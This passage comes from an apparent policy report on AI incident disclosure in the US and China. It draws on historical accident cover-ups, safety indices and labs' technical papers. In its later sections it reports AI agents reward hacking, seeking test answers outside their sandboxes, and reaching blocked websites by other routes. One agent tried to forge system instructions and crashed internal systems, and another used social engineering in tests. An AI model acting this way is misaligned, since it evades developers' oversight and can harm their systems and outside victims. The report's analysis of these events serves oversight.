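Career motives are the easiest of the three to test, because a promotion rule gives researchers a number to examine. In the early 2000s, Chinese workers died at many times the rate of workers in the United States or England, and officials won promotion largely by raising economic output. In 2004, the central government gave each province "death ceilings", annual limits on accidental deaths. Officials whose province exceeded its limit could lose their chance of promotion.

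Economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied the results of these death ceilings in a 2017 paper, which Fisman explains in the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017). Reported deaths fell by about 45 per cent between 2005 and 2012, roughly what the ceilings required. They divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling, so a ratio above one meant failure. The ratios clustered at exactly one and just below it. In Fisman's example, a province allowed 1,300 deaths would report 1,300 but not 1,301.

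Safer mines and factories would not produce that pattern. They would lower the ratios generally, leaving some provinces well under their limits and some unlucky ones slightly over. No official can control fatal accidents precisely enough to finish the year exactly at the limit. An official close to his limit could shut dangerous mines in December, which would improve safety and might explain some of the bunching, but hardly such a sharp break. Fisman and Wang also found no such break in the running totals, even at the end of the third quarter. It appeared only in the year-end figures that decided promotions.

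Some of the fall in deaths may still have been real. According to the paper, deaths fell further in provinces that also gave their city officials safety incentives. Those incentives may have made workplaces safer, or they may have given more people a reason to adjust the count. The bunching is good evidence of manipulation near the limit, but it doesn't show how much of the 45 per cent fall was lives saved and how much was deaths relabelled.

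Fisman and Wang claimed only that officials found some way to fudge the figures, not that deaths went unreported. Fisman compared this to reports that Chicago police, under pressure to reduce murders, had reclassified some of them as natural deaths. In the terms used here, the officials' conduct is closer to minimisation than to concealment, and its audience was their own superiors.

The case also weakens the objection that Chinese officials can blame a private company for its accident. The ceilings included deaths at private firms, and a provincial leader could lose his promotion over a mine he did not own or run. If Beijing judged officials by the number of AI incidents in their provinces, they would have the same reason to help a laboratory describe an incident as a failed test. The temptation would probably be greater, because an AI incident can be harder to verify than a death.

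### Two fires in oxygen

The effect of prestige is harder to isolate because no government publishes a target for it. The space race comes close to a test, since both superpowers staked their reputations on it and lost men to fires in oxygen-rich chambers.

Valentin Bondarenko was 24, the youngest of the first Soviet cosmonauts. On March 23, 1961, he was finishing a ten-day isolation exercise in a pressure chamber when he cleaned his skin with cotton wool soaked in alcohol and threw it away without looking. It landed on a hot plate. The chamber's air contained extra oxygen, which can make materials that barely smoulder in ordinary air burn fiercely, and his training suit caught fire. The doctor on duty needed several minutes to equalise the pressure before he could open the hatch, and Bondarenko died that day.

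Twenty days later Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. The Soviet public heard nothing about Bondarenko, but the leadership knew. In *Uncovering Soviet Disasters*, James Oberg (1988) quotes a top-secret order that the defence minister signed on April 16, four days after Gagarin's flight, to provide for Bondarenko's family "as befits the family of a cosmonaut". Officials had told the leadership about the death but not the public, as one would expect if they were protecting the country's image more than their own careers.

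Ordinary military secrecy could also explain this, since the Soviet Union did not name its cosmonauts before they flew. But Oberg found other things that are harder to explain without prestige. Soviet publishers painted Grigory Nelyubov out of group photographs after his commander expelled him over a scuffle with a military patrol, even though his face revealed no secret about rockets. Cosmonauts also gave cheerful accounts of the first spacewalk, in 1965, in which Alexei Leonov nearly died.

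The silence led to rumours of worse accidents. By 1973 Oberg had a list of about a dozen supposed disasters, including a crew lost in deep space after a solar flare, and he concluded that none of the alleged deaths in flight had happened. Two émigrés published garbled accounts of the fire that killed Bondarenko in 1982 and 1984. The newspaper Izvestia did not name him until April 1986, 25 years after his death.

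The American fire happened on January 27, 1967, during a launch-pad rehearsal for the first crewed Apollo mission. Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were sealed in the capsule in pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure. A spark, probably from faulty wiring, started a fire that filled the cabin within seconds. The hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to remove. Rescuers needed almost five minutes to get it off, and by then all three men were dead.

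NASA's administrator appointed a review board on the day of the Apollo 1 fire. Six of its eight members came from NASA, and the agency's own history, *Chariots for Apollo*, records that many journalists predicted the full story would never come out. They were largely wrong about the fire itself. The board reported after ten weeks, and *Moonport*, NASA's history of its launch site, quotes its finding that those responsible for the test "failed to identify it as being hazardous". The board also criticised the capsule's design, wiring and workmanship. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences held its own hearings, and its report, *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), called the board's work thorough and objective. NASA put off the first crewed Apollo flight by about a year and a half, though President Kennedy had promised a Moon landing before 1970.

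NASA was much less open about what it had known beforehand. In late 1965 General Samuel Phillips, who directed the Apollo programme, had sent North American Aviation, which built the capsule, a harsh critique of its management. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, Senator Walter Mondale asked about the document in February 1967 after a reporter tipped him off, and NASA at first denied that it existed. Congress got its first copy from an unofficial source. In remarks attached to the committee's report, Mondale accused NASA and the company of a "semantic waltz" over whether Phillips had written a report or only notes. NASA said it was protecting a confidential relationship with its contractor, and it may have been, but it also had a budget and a reputation to defend.

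| Accident | What the public knew beforehand | When the death became public | When the cause became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bondarenko's fire (1961) | Nothing | 1986 | 1986 |
| Apollo 1 (1967) | The crew's names and the planned flight | The same day | Within ten weeks, though not everything about the contractor |
| Soyuz 1 (1967) | The cosmonaut's name, once he was in orbit | Within about a day | The parachute failure at once, the background decades later |

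Soyuz 1 helps explain the difference between the two fires. Vladimir Komarov died when its parachute failed in April 1967, three months after the Apollo fire. The Soviet government had announced his flight, so it could hardly hide his death. But it kept the circumstances largely secret, as Air & Space Magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* recounts. An émigré engineer who had worked on the spacecraft wrote that four test flights had gone wrong and the Communist Party had ordered the launch anyway.

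The Soviet government's prestige was at stake in both 1961 and 1967, but it behaved differently the second time because discovery had become almost certain. NASA could not have hidden the deaths of three famous men at a launch site full of reporters either. In the rule's terms, p was close to one in both 1967 cases, which made disclosure the better choice however large D was. Once the deaths were public, the two governments handled the explanation differently. Congress could summon NASA's officials and a senator could act on a leak, while nobody in Moscow had such power over the Party. Prestige probably gave both governments a reason to hide the embarrassing parts, but the Soviet government had far more power to do so.

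### Could disclosure have prevented the Apollo fire?

Oberg thinks that merely knowing a similar fire had killed the cosmonaut Bondarenko might have been enough for the Americans to prevent the Apollo 1 fire. Both cabins had materials that burned easily in oxygen, no quick way out and no effective fire-fighting equipment.

John Charles, in *Could the CIA have prevented the Apollo 1 fire?*, doubts that the agency could have, because NASA already had plenty of warnings. He counts at least seven earlier fires in American test chambers. Three happened during uncrewed tests of Apollo's own life-support equipment, and another killed two Navy divers in 1965. NASA had also commissioned research on fires in oxygen-rich cabins. Two airmen died in a similar chamber in Texas within days of the Apollo fire, so even a national tragedy had not changed Air Force practice quickly enough.

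Charles adds that NASA was slow to learn from Soviet accidents it did know about. Three cosmonauts without pressure suits died in 1971 when their cabin lost its air. The Soviet programme then put its crews in suits for launch and landing, but shuttle astronauts did not get comparable ones until after the Challenger disaster in 1986.

Charles's argument is more convincing, because an agency that had overlooked its own fires would probably have overlooked one more. But no one can know what would have happened in 1967, and the death of a fellow spaceman might have moved the astronauts in a way that a burnt test rig did not. The false accounts of Leonov's spacewalk may have done more harm, because NASA had much less experience of its own to correct them. Oberg blames them for leading NASA to underestimate how hard it is to work outside a spacecraft, a mistake that nearly killed an American astronaut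 in 1966.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The Senate committee thought NASA's long record of safe tests in pure oxygen had made it complacent. Nineteen years later NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven, and again many people had seen signs of the danger without recognising them.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters, and cold made the rubber stiffer and slower to seal. On January 28, 1986, after a freezing night in Florida, hot gas escaped through a joint and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. It heard that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised the night before against launching, and it faulted managers for keeping such concerns from their superiors. The public naturally concluded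 that managers had knowingly risked seven lives to keep to a schedule.

Vaughan went through interviews and the commission's archive of more than 200,000 documents, and came to a different view. She found that the actions the commission considered violations had followed NASA's rules. The trouble had begun years earlier, when boosters sometimes came back from flights with damaged seals. Each time, engineers treated the damage as a new risk, traced it to some local cause, fixed it and declared the remaining risk acceptable. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* mentions one of the fixes, a heat-resistant putty. After each fix, the next few flights would go well, and the staff came to accept a little more damage as normal, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

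Schedule pressure still mattered. NASA had won over Congress in the 1970s by promising a shuttle that would fly often and largely pay for itself, and later put civilians on board to promote the programme. By the 1980s engineers took it for granted that they could not stop flying for a long series of tests. The schedule had already shaped what they thought reasonable, so they did not have to weigh safety against it each time.

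The night before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold by telephone. Thiokol's engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry, and NASA managers found mistakes in them and attacked the argument unusually harshly. Thiokol's representatives left the line to confer, and the company's managers overruled the engineers and came back recommending a launch. The people at the other two sites did not know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at those sites had expected a cancellation. After the accident, two of the commission's investigators compared temperature with booster damage across all the earlier launches and found a clear link. The engineers had the data before the launch, but nobody had thought to make that comparison.

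Vaughan may be too generous to the managers. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned the company in writing six months before the accident that a failed joint could kill the crew. But his memo fits her account in one respect, since his managers read it after years of flights that had returned safely. An outsider looking for a cover-up at the time would have found officials who sincerely believed the boosters were safe enough. A heavier penalty or a safe harbour would not have changed their minds, because they did not think they had anything to disclose.

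OpenAI's decision to restart its tests shortly before the Hugging Face attack looks similar. Competition between companies can evidently produce this pattern without government involvement, so an AI laboratory's silence about a hazard is weak evidence that national pride was the reason.

### Race rhetoric in Beijing and Washington

The US and Chinese governments both present AI as a contest. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. In October 2026 a columnist in The Korea Times wrote that Beijing had dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow development as an attempt to hold China back. An official who holds that view has a reason to dislike news of a Chinese accident, because it would strengthen the case for slowing down.

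The cases described so far do not show that the rhetoric has kept an incident from the public. None of the accounts of the Hugging Face, Medicare or Philadelphia incidents includes an official or executive asking for silence to protect the country's standing. The clearest written evidence of officials worrying about publicity is the Australian ministerial briefing on the Medicare breach. But Australia is not a leading contestant in the race, and its officials seem to have worried about domestic news coverage.

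American companies have published embarrassing accounts while their government talked of winning the AI race. Anthropic warned investors of "existential" dangers in the prospectus for its share offering, according to the same column. Race rhetoric is therefore not enough to silence a developer that faces pressure to disclose from securities law, victims and reporters, though it may still affect how much the developer says. China's Ministry of State Security has already publicised one of OpenAI's incidents, and an American company that expects the same treatment has another reason to keep its next account short. This is an inference from the ministry's behaviour, and no company has given it as a reason.

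Chinese sources have also discussed the hazards. In September the government published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that AI shows a "self-accelerating trend" and takes seriously the question of whether it could escape human control. The government also issued it in English, apparently for Western readers. A paper that DeepSeek's founder helped to write calls agents' behaviour "untrustworthy". Prestige can encourage such candour, because a country gains standing by seeming responsible. But a general warning is much less damaging to a government's standing than naming the laboratory where something went wrong. The Soviet Union, too, was more willing to discuss the dangers of spaceflight than Bondarenko's death.

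Even if a government suppressed an account of an AI incident, pride would be only one possible reason. A rival could also learn what an agent can do from a detailed account of how it escaped. The Bondarenko case is fairly good evidence about prestige because the Soviet Union would have given away nothing of military value by admitting that cotton wool had landed on a hot plate. The motive for concealing an AI incident would usually be harder to identify.

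After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's summit in September, their governments announced a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The channel could help a little in distinguishing prestige from technical secrecy as a motive for concealment, since a government that privately told its rival about an accident but didn't tell its own citizens would be unlikely to be protecting a technical secret. The precedent is poor, though. When a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in 2023, the Pentagon called its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line and they declined the call.

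## Do Chinese developers publish less about safety than American ones?

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, checked what China's leading AI companies had published and reported in October 2026 that it had found very few safety results. It published no matching count for American companies, so comparing the two countries requires other evidence.

### Thirty-one results for 857 releases

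According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Only 31 releases (3.6 per cent) had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model, and nine (1.1 per cent) had one by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The other 13 had some disclosure that did not qualify, presumably because it was too general.

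To qualify, a developer had to publish a result about a named model. The result could concern harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. A statement that the company had trained or tested the model for safety did not count. For example, Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, reports that DeepSeek's public description of its training includes safety evaluations, mock attacks and internal systems for managing risk. The description covers DeepSeek's process but gives no results for any particular model.

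The researchers looked in model cards, launch notes and technical reports, and they acknowledged that results might exist elsewhere. The study therefore measures only what companies published. A company could have tested every model and kept the results private.

They also treated each size and version of a model as a separate release, and did not count a result for the main version as a result for the smaller ones. This can greatly change the percentages. For example, two invented companies might each have four families of models and publish safety results for the main model in two of them.

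| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Model families | 4 | 4 |
| Versions in each family | 10 | 2 |
| Total releases | 40 | 8 |
| Releases with a published result | 2 | 2 |
| Share of releases with a result | 5% | 25% |
| Share of families with a result | 50% | 50% |

Company A looks five times worse than Company B, though it published just as much about the same number of model families. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the nine companies by their percentages because the companies name and divide their models differently. The method probably puts Chinese developers in general at a disadvantage, since many of them publish open weights in a range of sizes to suit different computers. But there is a reason for it, since a smaller or altered version of a model can behave differently from the one the developer tested.

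Counting by family would raise the 3.6 per cent, but most families might still have reached the public without any published safety result. If the 857 releases belonged to about 86 families of ten, and every published result concerned a different family, 36 per cent of the families would have a result and about 10 per cent would have had one by launch. The 3.6 per cent also covers 2021, when few developers anywhere published such results, so a figure for 2026 alone would be a better guide to current habits.

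SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model together with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. American companies have published system cards, which describe a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, for some of their major launches. The finding about Chinese developers does not depend on how SemiAnalysis counted versions, but the American percentage might also have been low if it had counted every minor American version as well.

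### Two indices that cover both countries

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison because it examines one leading model from each company. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). One of the experts was Zeng Yi, the Beijing scientist who warned officials about AI's "Chernobyl moment".

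| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Published dangerous-capability tests for its leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US (parent company) | 2.01 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D | No |
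| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | D | Yes, in brief |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | D- | No |

The last column is the most useful here because it records whether a company published something rather than what experts thought of it. All five American companies had published tests of whether their models could help with biological or chemical weapons and with cyberattacks, but none of the three Chinese companies had. Z.ai did report that GLM-5 scored 43.2 per cent on a test of finding flaws in real software, but it presented this as a skill rather than a risk.

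The American companies varied. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their methods at length and explained how dangerous they judged each model to be. xAI compared Grok 4.1 with other models on a handful of standard tests and did not assign it a risk level. Mistral, a French company under European law, published no such tests either, so the gap is not simply between China and everyone else. Companies behind the frontier may also believe that their models are not yet dangerous enough to need these tests. Huawei's Eric Xu gave a similar reason for China's silence about incidents.

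The information-sharing grades are harder to interpret. Three of the ten indicators behind them record whether a company has reported to a G7 scheme, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or joined a pledge made at a summit in Seoul. China is outside the G7, and its companies have less reason to sign a European code. Another indicator records support for a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, a cause the institute itself promotes. Z.ai's chief executive signed it, while no leader of the American companies did.

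The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and struggles to distinguish a company that does little from one that publishes little. Its low grades for Chinese companies therefore partly reflect how little they publish, which SemiAnalysis also found. The institute also sent each company questions. Four of the five American companies and Z.ai answered, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

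A developer can publish its test results without being as open about accidents. OpenAI had one of the best records for publishing tests, but it took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. It also told the institute that no written policy required it to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

Stanford University's index is broader and less concerned with safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators, covering matters such as training data, computing power, risks and the effects of models in use. The average score was 40, well below the year before (Stanford University, *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, 2025). Some of the fall may reflect stricter marking, as the researchers had raised the standard for several indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*,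 2025). The 2025 edition was also the first to include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

American companies came both first and last. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each, and the two Chinese companies fell in between. The university's AI institute, Stanford HAI, concluded that transparency depended mainly on how much each company chose to value it, and much less on industry-wide incentives. The 81-point gap between American companies supports that reading, because nationality can't explain it.

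Some American companies, like some Chinese ones, did not submit a report on themselves. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted one. The Stanford team had to compile the evidence for DeepSeek, Alibaba, Anthropic and xAI. The models it assessed, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4, are now several generations old, so the Stanford index is weaker evidence about 2026 than the Future of Life Institute's.

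The indices support the claim that the leading American developers publish much more about dangerous capabilities than the leading Chinese ones do, but not the broader gap that the 3.6 per cent figure might suggest. The weakest American companies are close to the Chinese ones on most of the institute's grades.

### Chinese research papers and what they admit

Chinese researchers write a good deal about AI safety in general. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* cites a database kept by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, in which Chinese safety papers rose from a couple a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026. The podcast's host put the output of the United States and other English-speaking countries at between 50 and a few hundred. Few of the Chinese papers can have been test results for a company's own new product, because SemiAnalysis found only 31 of those.

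Developers also describe their models' misbehaviour in technical papers about how they built the models. Colville reviewed the papers that Chinese laboratories published in 2026 and found that all the laboratories were struggling with reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the task as its developers intended. The best-known example comes from the American company OpenAI, where researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game in 2016. It learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same three targets, because this earned more points than finishing the race. In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team wrote that reward hacking was "an inevitable consequence" of training a model hard towards an imperfect goal.

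An agent that optimises only for its score may look for test answers outside its sandbox. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek all reported agents that used network access to do this. DeepSeek admitted the most, reporting that its model reached an outside website by another route after the company had denied it access, tried to forge official instructions to the system and brought down some of DeepSeek's internal systems. These look like incidents, not just failed tests.

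Moonshot disclosed that Kimi K3 had sometimes crashed its systems in early testing, and explained that more capable agents "explore more aggressively". But Colville notes that Moonshot did not mention the model's tendency to leave its sandbox in search of answers, which an American company observed in its own test in August. In posts about two of its models, MiniMax wrote frankly about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in realistic chatbots, but did not say whether the models had tried to leave their sandboxes. Outsiders cannot tell whether MiniMax saw no such attempts or left them out.

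In late September, Alibaba published a comparison of its own Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox. Alibaba reported that Qwen3.8 had also made such attempts, though the company had an obvious reason to publish a test in which a rival did worst. The researchers did not measure whether any attempt succeeded, which would be the most useful result for someone interested in accidents.

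None of the Chinese papers Colville reviewed described an agent escaping a properly secured sandbox or causing a security incident in someone else's systems, and he knew of no outside evaluator who had found evidence of either. The public record therefore contains no Chinese equivalent of the Hugging Face attack.

DeepSeek received a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute, even though its engineers have written openly about what went wrong. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* points to a figure deep in DeepSeek's technical papers, where the company also reported that its model gave in to jailbreaks up to three times as often as comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek added that a separate risk-control system had solved the problem. The institute was mostly looking for safety frameworks, whistleblowing policies and tests for dangerous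 capabilities, and DeepSeek has published none of these.

### Why a paper is not an incident report

The people who write a technical paper want to explain how they built a model. They describe a failure if it taught them something or if they have a solution, and they can leave out other failures without misleading anyone about their method. They publish when the model or the research is ready, which may be months after a failure happened.

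A collection of incident reports lets a regulator see whether the same fault keeps recurring. The EU's code of practice, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, asks companies to report when a serious incident happened, who was harmed and how, what part the model played, what the root cause was and what they have done about it. They must also keep updating the authorities until they have resolved it. Technical papers are much less useful for spotting recurring faults, because each team decides which failures to include and how much to explain.

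Papers, such as Alibaba's account of its cryptocurrency-mining agent, are also easy to overlook. OpenAI's accounts of its 2026 incidents had serious gaps, but they at least named the victims and dated the main events.

Yet Chinese laboratories may have admitted some events in papers that they would have left out of an official notice, had one been required. A researcher can win professional credit for describing a strange failure, whereas a lawyer reviewing an incident report will mainly see the risk of a lawsuit. Alibaba even benefited from its candour, as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited the company with dealing properly with its agent's unauthorised behaviour.

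That advantage lasts only as long as nobody objects to what the papers contain. Colville expects individual laboratories and the Chinese leaders above them to decide what to disclose in future, and he notes that public information about emergencies in China has declined under Xi Jinping. An agent that crashes its developer's own servers is unlikely to embarrass anyone powerful, but if one damaged a hospital or a bank, the researchers might no longer be free to publish an account of it.

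### Results without names

Some Chinese test results are public, but readers cannot match them to specific models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, released safety evaluations of 15 models in July 2025. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the results in ChinAI, a newsletter in which Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese documents.

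Nine of the models came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu, which is now called Z.ai, and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated the risk from one model as controllable, from three as low, from nine as medium and from two as high. Ding found that CAICT had left the names out of most of the results it reported. Eleven models were rated medium or high risk, and Zhipu and DeepSeek had only six models between them, so at least five of the eleven were Alibaba's. But a business choosing between these models could not learn which two were high-risk.

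CAICT does not consistently name the models it reports on. In a report with the financial technology company Ant Group, it named DeepSeek's R1 and said that 6 per cent of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories. The same report gave no name for a model whose harmful output rose by 200 per cent under attack, describing it only as a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025.

CAICT may need to keep companies anonymous to get their cooperation. It works with an industry alliance to persuade companies to take part, and it invited them to register their models for the 2026 round. Companies might stay away if they expected CAICT to publish their failures. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement with their own institute, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also inspects their plants and publishes what it finds. Chinese AI has no public counterpart to the Commission's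 inspections and published findings.

CAICT planned to award certificates and publicise results after the 2026 tests. If it names only the models that pass, customers will not know whether an unlisted model failed or never entered.

These tests also help to explain SemiAnalysis's figures. A result that does not name the model would not meet its definition of a disclosure, so a government-affiliated institute may have tested some of the 813 releases with no disclosure. The Chinese authorities probably know more about the safety of Chinese models than the public does, which is bad for customers and foreign governments.

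Z.ai's list of software vulnerabilities also disappeared from public view. According to Colville, the company had claimed that the list contained only flaws already made public. If so, the usual reason for keeping flaws secret was weak. The list may still have shown attackers how good GLM-5.3 was at finding flaws, and Z.ai may have preferred not to advertise that. The removal makes it harder for outsiders to judge the model's abilities, but it is poor evidence of hidden accidents because the flaws were in other people's software, not in Z.ai's own operations.

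The standard of transparency among Chinese developers is low. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers. But when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it noted that the company had reported no results of its own on agent security tests, which measure whether an attacker can hijack an agent.

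### State backing and the missing number of incidents

All nine developers in SemiAnalysis's study are companies, so its figures cannot show whether state backing makes a laboratory more secretive. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which depends mainly on government money, offers slight evidence that it does not. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, describes a safety assessment of roughly 100 pages in which the laboratory's researchers examined about 20 Chinese and Western models and reached findings similar to those of Western laboratories. On this evidence, a state-backed institute published more about dangerous capabilities than the leading Chinese companies had. But a laboratory risks little by publishing the weaknesses of other developers' models, and a safety assessment is much less embarrassing than an account of an accident on its own servers.

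The published record cannot show how many incidents happened in either country. The number developers publish depends on how many occur, what share they notice and what share of those they choose to publish. For example, one country's laboratories might have 10 incidents, notice 5 and publish 4, while another's have 40, notice 8 and publish 4. The published counts would be equal, even though the second country had four times as many incidents and its laboratories missed most of them.

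The figures could also mislead in the other direction, because a country whose developers monitor their agents closely and publish what they find will appear to have more accidents than one whose developers do neither. The longer American list of incidents in 2026 may reflect more capable agents, better monitoring, greater willingness to publish or all of these. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by searching its old agent runs. A Chinese laboratory that had never made such a search would have nothing to publish, even if its managers were honest.

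## Can outsiders detect an AI incident that the developer does not report?

Observability, the chance that outsiders will detect an incident without the developer's help, differs greatly between technologies. The alarm at Forsmark revealed the Chernobyl accident because fallout crosses borders. In two more recent military accidents, outsiders learned a good deal from physical traces but also made mistakes and left important questions unanswered.

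### Radiation at Nyonoksa

On August 8, 2019, an explosion killed at least five people near Nyonoksa, a village beside a missile test site on Russia's White Sea coast. The defence ministry announced that a liquid-fuelled engine had exploded, that two people had died and that radiation was normal. But the nearby city of Severodvinsk posted a notice that two of its meters had recorded a brief rise in radiation. The city removed the notice that evening, according to a chronology by Krzyzaniak (2019) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Two days later Rosatom, the state nuclear company, said that five of its employees had died in a test involving "isotopic sources of fuel".

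Russia hosts seven stations that sample the air for radioactive particles. They belong to a worldwide network that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) uses to detect secret nuclear tests, and 184 governments can see the data. The two stations nearest the accident stopped transmitting on August 10. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that only two of the seven were still sending data by August 13, though other accounts counted four silent stations instead of five. Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues", and a deputy foreign minister later said that sharing the data was voluntary. *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* (RFE/RL, 2019) reports that the president's spokesman told reporters he did not know who the station operators answered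 to.

Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) considered whether the stations could have failed together by coincidence. As an illustration, if each station is out of service 5 per cent of the time and the stations fail independently, the chance of finding at least five of the seven down together is about six in a million. But a single fault can disable stations that share a network, so the low figure does not prove that anyone switched them off.

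The location of the outages is more suspicious. The two stations that kept working were not near the path of the radioactive cloud, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country’s August 8 nuclear blast* (2019). But two of the silent stations resumed by August 20 and began sending the missing data. A government trying to destroy evidence probably would not do that, though the delay would have given it time to look at the data first.

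Foreign observers struggled to interpret what they detected. Norway found radioactive iodine near the Russian border but could not link it to the explosion, since its stations there pick up iodine six to eight times a year. A Norwegian monitoring institute reported a second explosion two hours after the first, then said four days later that the signal might have come from mining in Finland. A commentary at the University of Vienna (2019) noted that the Russian authorities had taken none of the precautions expected after a reactor accident, such as handing out iodine tablets. Its assessment changed on August 26, when Russia's state meteorological institute published the strongest public evidence that a reactor was involved, a list of isotopes that experts recognised as products of nuclear fission.

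The US government concluded that a nuclear reaction had occurred while a crew was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the seabed, where it had lain since a failed test in early 2018. *U.S. Reveals Assessment of Russian Explosion* (Bugos, 2019) reports that the American official who announced this said the radiation cloud "was not dangerous per se" and that he objected to the cover-up. Russian officials had described the event as a weapons test. Outsiders can be fairly confident that a small reactor was involved, but they cannot check what the crew was doing or why the stations stopped transmitting.

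### A submarine at a pier in Wuhan

In 2024 Thomas Shugart, a former American submariner at the Center for a New American Security, noticed an unfamiliar submarine in satellite images of a shipyard in Wuhan. By mid-June four crane barges had gathered where it had been moored (TWZ, *China’s New Nuclear Submarine Sank During Mysterious Incident In Wuhan*, 2024). The Associated Press examined a commercial image from June 15 and saw what appeared to be a submarine wholly or partly under water (Taipei Times, 2024). Shugart pointed out the activity in July, but few people paid attention until September 26, when The Wall Street Journal quoted unnamed American officials as saying that China's newest nuclear-powered attack submarine had sunk.

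*New Chinese nuclear attack submarine sank during construction, US official says* (Copp, 2024) quotes the Chinese embassy in Washington as saying it was "not familiar with the situation". The foreign ministry gave a similar answer the next day. Russia had at least admitted that an explosion had happened.

Analysts still disagree about whether a vessel sank and, if so, what kind it was. J. Michael Dahm and P. W. Singer, in Defense One's *What reports got wrong about China’s ‘sunken nuclear submarine’* (2024), doubted that it was nuclear-powered, because China's only known yard for nuclear submarines is elsewhere and the images showed no sign of a nuclear emergency response. Kirchberger and Carlson (2025), in *Neither Fish Nor Fowl*, suggested that it might be a conventional submarine with a small auxiliary reactor and left open whether an accident had occurred. Shugart told The Washington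 Times (2024) that such a system would not surprise him. The head of US naval intelligence, in *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes* (2026), still described the class as a small, low-power nuclear submarine but did not mention a sinking.

The American officials probably had better evidence than the commercial images. But they also had a stake in the story, and one of them used it to question the quality of China's defence industry. The images made an accident hard to hide, but they did not show its cause, whether anyone died or whether the submarine carried nuclear fuel.

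### The traces an AI agent leaves

An AI incident produces no equivalent of the radioactive cloud that can reveal a nuclear accident to outsiders. Satellites can photograph a data centre, and analysts can estimate its power use, but an agent hacking a bank may run on the same processors and draw the same power as one writing a spreadsheet. The evidence is mostly in computer records, most of which belong to the developer or the victim.

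*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research institute GovAI, reports that the public had learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an example involving evaluators, in which a Claude agent used social engineering (manipulating people) during tests permitted by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

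A victim's logs can reveal the most. They record which accounts connected to a server, when, and which files they opened. An investigator can often use them to reconstruct the whole break-in, but somebody first has to notice that something is wrong. Hugging Face did, while Services Australia and Philadelphia's police learned what had happened only when the developers told them.

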